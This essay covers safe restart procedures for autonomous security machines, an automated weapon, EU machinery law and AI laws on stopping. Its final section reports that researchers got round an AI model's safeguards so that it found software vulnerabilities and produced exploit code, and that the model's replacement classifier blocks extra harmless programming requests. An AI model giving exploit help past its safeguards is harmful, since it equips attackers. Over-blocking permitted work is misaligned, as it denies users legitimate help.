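Ding and colleagues report that the Siemens group's walking robot needs a two-part reset. The operator clears the light curtain or releases the emergency button, then confirms on a screen that the robot may move again. The robot stays powered and balancing throughout, so anyone who walks up to inspect it is beside a live machine.

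The condition that all safeguards must work makes more sense if it covers only the safeguards that each machine's reset depends on, listed in advance. If the officers applied it to the whole site, a dead camera at the north fence would prevent them from resetting a gate on the south side. For the weapon, the list would include its stop button, the break in its firing circuit and the supervising officer's view of the yard. For a pedestrian gate, it would include the handle that lets people out.

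### Europe's rules for machines that drive themselves

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace a 2006 directive and set safety rules for new machinery in the EU, including autonomous mobile machines. The EU has since amended the Regulation to fit the AI Act, but a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment gives the same start date. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, industry representatives have asked for some of the rules on tampering and software records to start on 11 December 2027 instead.

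The Regulation excludes weapons, and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. At the example site, it would cover new patrol robots and a new motorised gate, but not the weapon. Robots that reached the market under the old directive before January 2027 do not have to meet the new rules.

Under the Regulation, a machine may start only when somebody deliberately operates a control, and the same applies to restarting it after a stop, "whatever the cause". The operator must be able to make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. Mobile machines need this warning only when they reverse, but a site could reasonably have its patrol robots sound one every time.

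As an exception, machines in automatic mode may restart without human intervention if this does not create a hazard. This suits a robot that waits for a fox to cross the path and then drives on, but is much less suitable for one that has just hit somebody. Perez describes a security robot that collided with a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, then resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The child had a scrape and some bruising, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The robot had just failed to avoid a child, so its detection of a clear path was poor evidence that it should carry on.

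The Regulation also sets limits on the supervisor, a person who watches an autonomous machine remotely but not continuously. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The system must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

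These are good conditions for a remote restart. Read literally, though, they also apply to a remote stop, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not stop the robot. A site buying patrol robots should ask the manufacturer whether the remote stop still works without the camera feed.

### Where should people reset the stop?

Suppose somebody presses the emergency stop button on a patrol robot, and officers later want to use the robot again. *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, answers a customer who asked whether a control centre could reset several linked machines. It says that ISO 13850 allows a reset only at the device where somebody gave the stop, and only after the hazard has gone. Under this rule somebody has to walk up to the robot to reset it, which is useful because an officer looking at a screen may not know why the button was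 pressed.

The argument for remote reset is that the yard may be too dangerous to enter, because toxic gas could still be there or an intruder could be hiding. Visiting every machine also takes time. If six robots and the weapon each take four minutes to reach and check, one guard needs 28 minutes to reset them all, while an intruder needs only eight minutes to get through a locked gate. More guards would finish sooner, but they would have to leave their posts.

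Pilz's reading protects people from the weapon less than it seems to, because it requires a reset at the stop button rather than at the machine. If the supervising officer stopped the weapon with a button in the control room, resetting that button would follow the rule even if nobody had looked at the yard. Pilz suggests extra reset devices where people cannot see the whole area from the stop button. The example site could put a second reset button at the edge of the yard, behind a protective wall with a window, and require officers to reset both buttons.

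Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance somebody is still in the yard after an emergency, and that a camera check misses such a person one time in 50. The officers would then reset the weapon with an unseen person in front of it once in 1,000 restorations. A second, equally good and independent check would reduce this to once in 50,000. But smoke or darkness can make two ordinary cameras fail together, so a thermal camera or a guard at the window would help more than another ordinary camera.

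A reasonable compromise is to base the reset rules on what each machine can do to people. Fence sensors can't hurt anyone, so officers should be able to reset them remotely. Officers could also restart a patrol robot from the control room if they stopped it from there, its scanner works and an officer can see it. But if somebody pressed the button on the robot itself, it should stay stopped until a person reaches it, because whoever pressed the button probably saw something that the officers in the control room did not. The site loses that robot for longer, but the other robots can drive over and send back pictures of it.

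The weapon is the hardest case because it is most needed during an attack, when nobody can safely go to the yard. If a site permits a remote reset, the reset should return the weapon only to human-approved mode. An officer then has to look at the target before every shot and may notice a person whom the first check missed. In automatic mode, the weapon might fire without anyone looking again.

### A restoration procedure for the example site

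None of these standards explains how to switch a whole site's defences back on. The procedure below combines the machine-safety rules with lessons from the accidents and attacks described so far. Nobody has tested it at a real site.

1. Confirm that the emergency is over. Somebody with a view of the yard states what the danger was and how they know that it has gone, and staff account for everyone who was inside.
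2. Find the cause. Technicians copy the logs before anyone restarts anything. A machine whose stop nobody can explain stays off.
3. Check the software. Technicians compare each machine's program, settings and data files with the trusted copy.
4. Read out the mode of every unit. One officer reads it aloud, a second confirms it and states what the next command will make the unit do, and the person in command hears both. Any weapon in automatic mode goes to human approval now.
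5. Authenticate two officers by a separate channel, one that did not carry the order to restore.
6. Reset without motion. Everyone stands clear, the officers cancel any old orders still waiting, and they reset the stop. If anything moves, they stop it again and go back to step 2.
7. Restore the sensors first, then the barriers, then the unarmed robots, and finally the weapon under human approval.
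8. Test each part, beginning with its stop. The extra guards stay at their posts until the tests are finished.
9. Return the weapon to automatic mode by a separate command, if the site still wants it there.

Authorised people need to check the logs before restarting a defence because the restart may overwrite them. Perez warns that cutting the power to an AI agent can also destroy or corrupt the records needed to reconstruct what it did. If that has already happened, technicians may have to rely on records from the fence cameras and the other machines.

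For the software check, technicians can use a digital fingerprint, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Almost any change to the file produces a different number. A version number alone is weak evidence, since malware can leave it unchanged. Technicians should compute the fingerprint on a separate computer, because a controller that an attacker has altered could report the fingerprint of the original program. The European Union's new rules will make the software check easier for patrol robots. A machine will have to identify the software it needs to operate safely, make that information easily accessible at all times, and collect evidence of any intervention in the software, whether legitimate or not.

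The Regulation also has a rule that helps with the fourth step. If a machine's modes need different protective measures or procedures, the machine must have a selector that people can lock in each position, and each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. The rule does not apply to weapons, but a site can still insist on such a selector when it buys a weapon. Officers could then lock the weapon in human-approved mode, and the control room could not set it to fire by itself until somebody unlocked the selector.

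Two keys are enough for the steps that lead to human approval. Returning to automatic mode should require a third key, because it is rarely urgent.

The order in the seventh step is meant to end the worst part of the off period early. Once the sensors work and the gates are locked, the guards can again arrive in time, so the site is reasonably well protected before anyone touches the weapon. For the same reason, locking the gates shouldn't have to wait for an hour-long inspection of the weapon. The officers can take the sensors and gates through all the relevant steps first, which may take only a few minutes, and then repeat the steps for the robots.

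Tired people can easily skip a step. The Regulation requires devices that enforce the order of starting and stopping wherever safety depends on it, and a site could use such devices for its whole restoration. The weapon's controller might block re-arming until sensors show that the gates are locked. One broken gate sensor would then keep the weapon off, so the site also needs an override that requires at least as many keys as re-arming does.

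The tests should resemble real use. A guard can walk up to the fence to set off a sensor, and an officer can press the stop button on a moving robot. Technicians can remove the weapon's ammunition and check that it holds fire when they stop it as it tracks a dummy target, and then when the officer refuses permission to fire.

If an attack begins when the officers have reached only the third step, they will not finish an hour's inspection, and they will ignore a procedure that requires it. The site should decide beforehand which checks they may skip. They could postpone the full investigation and most of the tests, but they should still read out the mode, which takes only seconds. They could use the same shortened list if the extra guards were about to reach their limit. A weapon re-armed this way should remain under human approval until the officers have completed the missing steps.

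### Which failures would it have caught?

| Earlier failure | Step most likely to catch it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A Patriot fired when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" | 4 | The officer would have heard that the batteries were in automatic mode |
| The captain of the Hanit did not know that defences were off | 4 | The person in command hears the state of every unit |
| Therac-25 operators continued treatment after unexplained pauses | 2 | An unexplained stop keeps the machine off |
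| The Saudi plant restarted with malware in its safety controllers | 3 | The program would probably not have matched a trusted copy |
| A robot moves when a loose cable reconnects | 6 | People stand clear, and no old drive command is waiting |
| A failed login server locks out the officers | 5 | The separate channel does not use that server |
| A patrol robot has learned to avoid the car park | 8 | A test patrol shows the gap |

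A table like this is easy to draw up afterwards. The Patriot crews had very little time once the false missile appeared, so the readout would have helped only if they had done it earlier, when ending standby in a quiet period. The engineers at the Saudi plant reportedly believed they had found an ordinary fault, which would have satisfied the second step. They would have discovered the malware only if they had checked the software anyway.

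The Therac-25 row is probably the most optimistic. The machine's operators saw harmless faults all the time and had patients waiting. If a clinic had ordered them to investigate every pause, they might well have found a way round the order. The step can work only where unexplained stops are rare, which depends on how well the machines are built and maintained.

The table leaves out two failures because neither involved a restart. The Patriot at Dhahran had been running for too long, and nobody begins a restoration procedure for a system that seems to be working. At Bhopal, the refrigeration had been off for months without anyone trying to bring it back. A site could catch some failures like these by reading out the mode of every unit at each change of shift, whether or not anything has happened.

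### What it would still miss

Testing finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Twenty tests in a row will miss a fault that appears once in a hundred uses about 82% of the time. The Therac-25's overdose in Texas could happen only if an operator made a particular correction while setting up the machine, and a routine test might never have included that correction.

The procedure also restores a defence only to its previous condition. If the weapon mistook contractors for intruders before, it will do so again unless the investigation of the cause finds the error and somebody corrects it. Until then, human approval helps as long as the officer keeps checking carefully.

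Two officers can complete every step even if both are corrupt or both believe the same false story. Honest officers can also complete them if an attacker has altered the trusted copy, because the altered program will then match it. Confirming that the emergency is over does not show whether somebody caused it in order to watch how the site responds. After a suspicious stop, the managers should assume that an observer knows where the extra guards stand and how long they stay, and should change both.

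### The law on restarting AI systems

Machinery law offers plenty of guidance on restarting, but AI-specific laws offer very little. Perez's survey covers forty documents, ranging from national laws to technical standards and company policies. Seven of them contain binding requirements about stopping, but even these do not fully set out when operation may resume. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

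Of the seven acts, only the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of Korea's two provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or withdraw somebody's right to use it. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

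People deciding whether to restart a system need to know how it stopped, and here too the laws require little. The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term. It specifies whom companies must notify, but Perez finds that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. One of the Chinese measures does require a provider that stops a service because of a major security threat to store the records, which would at least help investigators find the cause.

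Some documents without legal force come closer to setting a condition for resuming. OpenAI's safety policy commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. A Californian bill on companion chatbots, which did not pass, would have silenced a chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The bill is the closest of these to the example site's procedure, because it specified who had to review what before the chatbot could continue.

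Perez concludes that there is little law on stopping AI, and for general AI systems he is probably right. But his survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, and it does not list the EU's machinery rules. From January 2027, those rules will set binding restart requirements for patrol robots in Europe because they are machines, while AI agents that run only on computers will have no equivalent rules.

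### The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even without such rules, the two AI models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 came back under conditions, according to the company's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive computer security.

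Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government issued its export-control order on 12 June. The government had ordered a narrow stop, but Anthropic could only carry out a much broader one because it could not single out foreign nationals.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

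Like the example site's procedure, this one involved finding a cause, correcting it, testing the correction and restoring access in stages. But the example site would bring back its most dangerous machine last, whereas here the model with fewer safeguards returned first, to a small group of approved users. Limiting who has access can be a reasonable substitute for limiting the machine, provided the supplier can identify the users.

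The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restored model was slightly less useful than the one the company had withdrawn. Anthropic argues that the original danger was small, because every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the report that government testers viewed the safeguards favourably also comes from the company. The government has never published its order, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence with whatever condition the company had to meet, and another company in the same position would not know what it had to prove.
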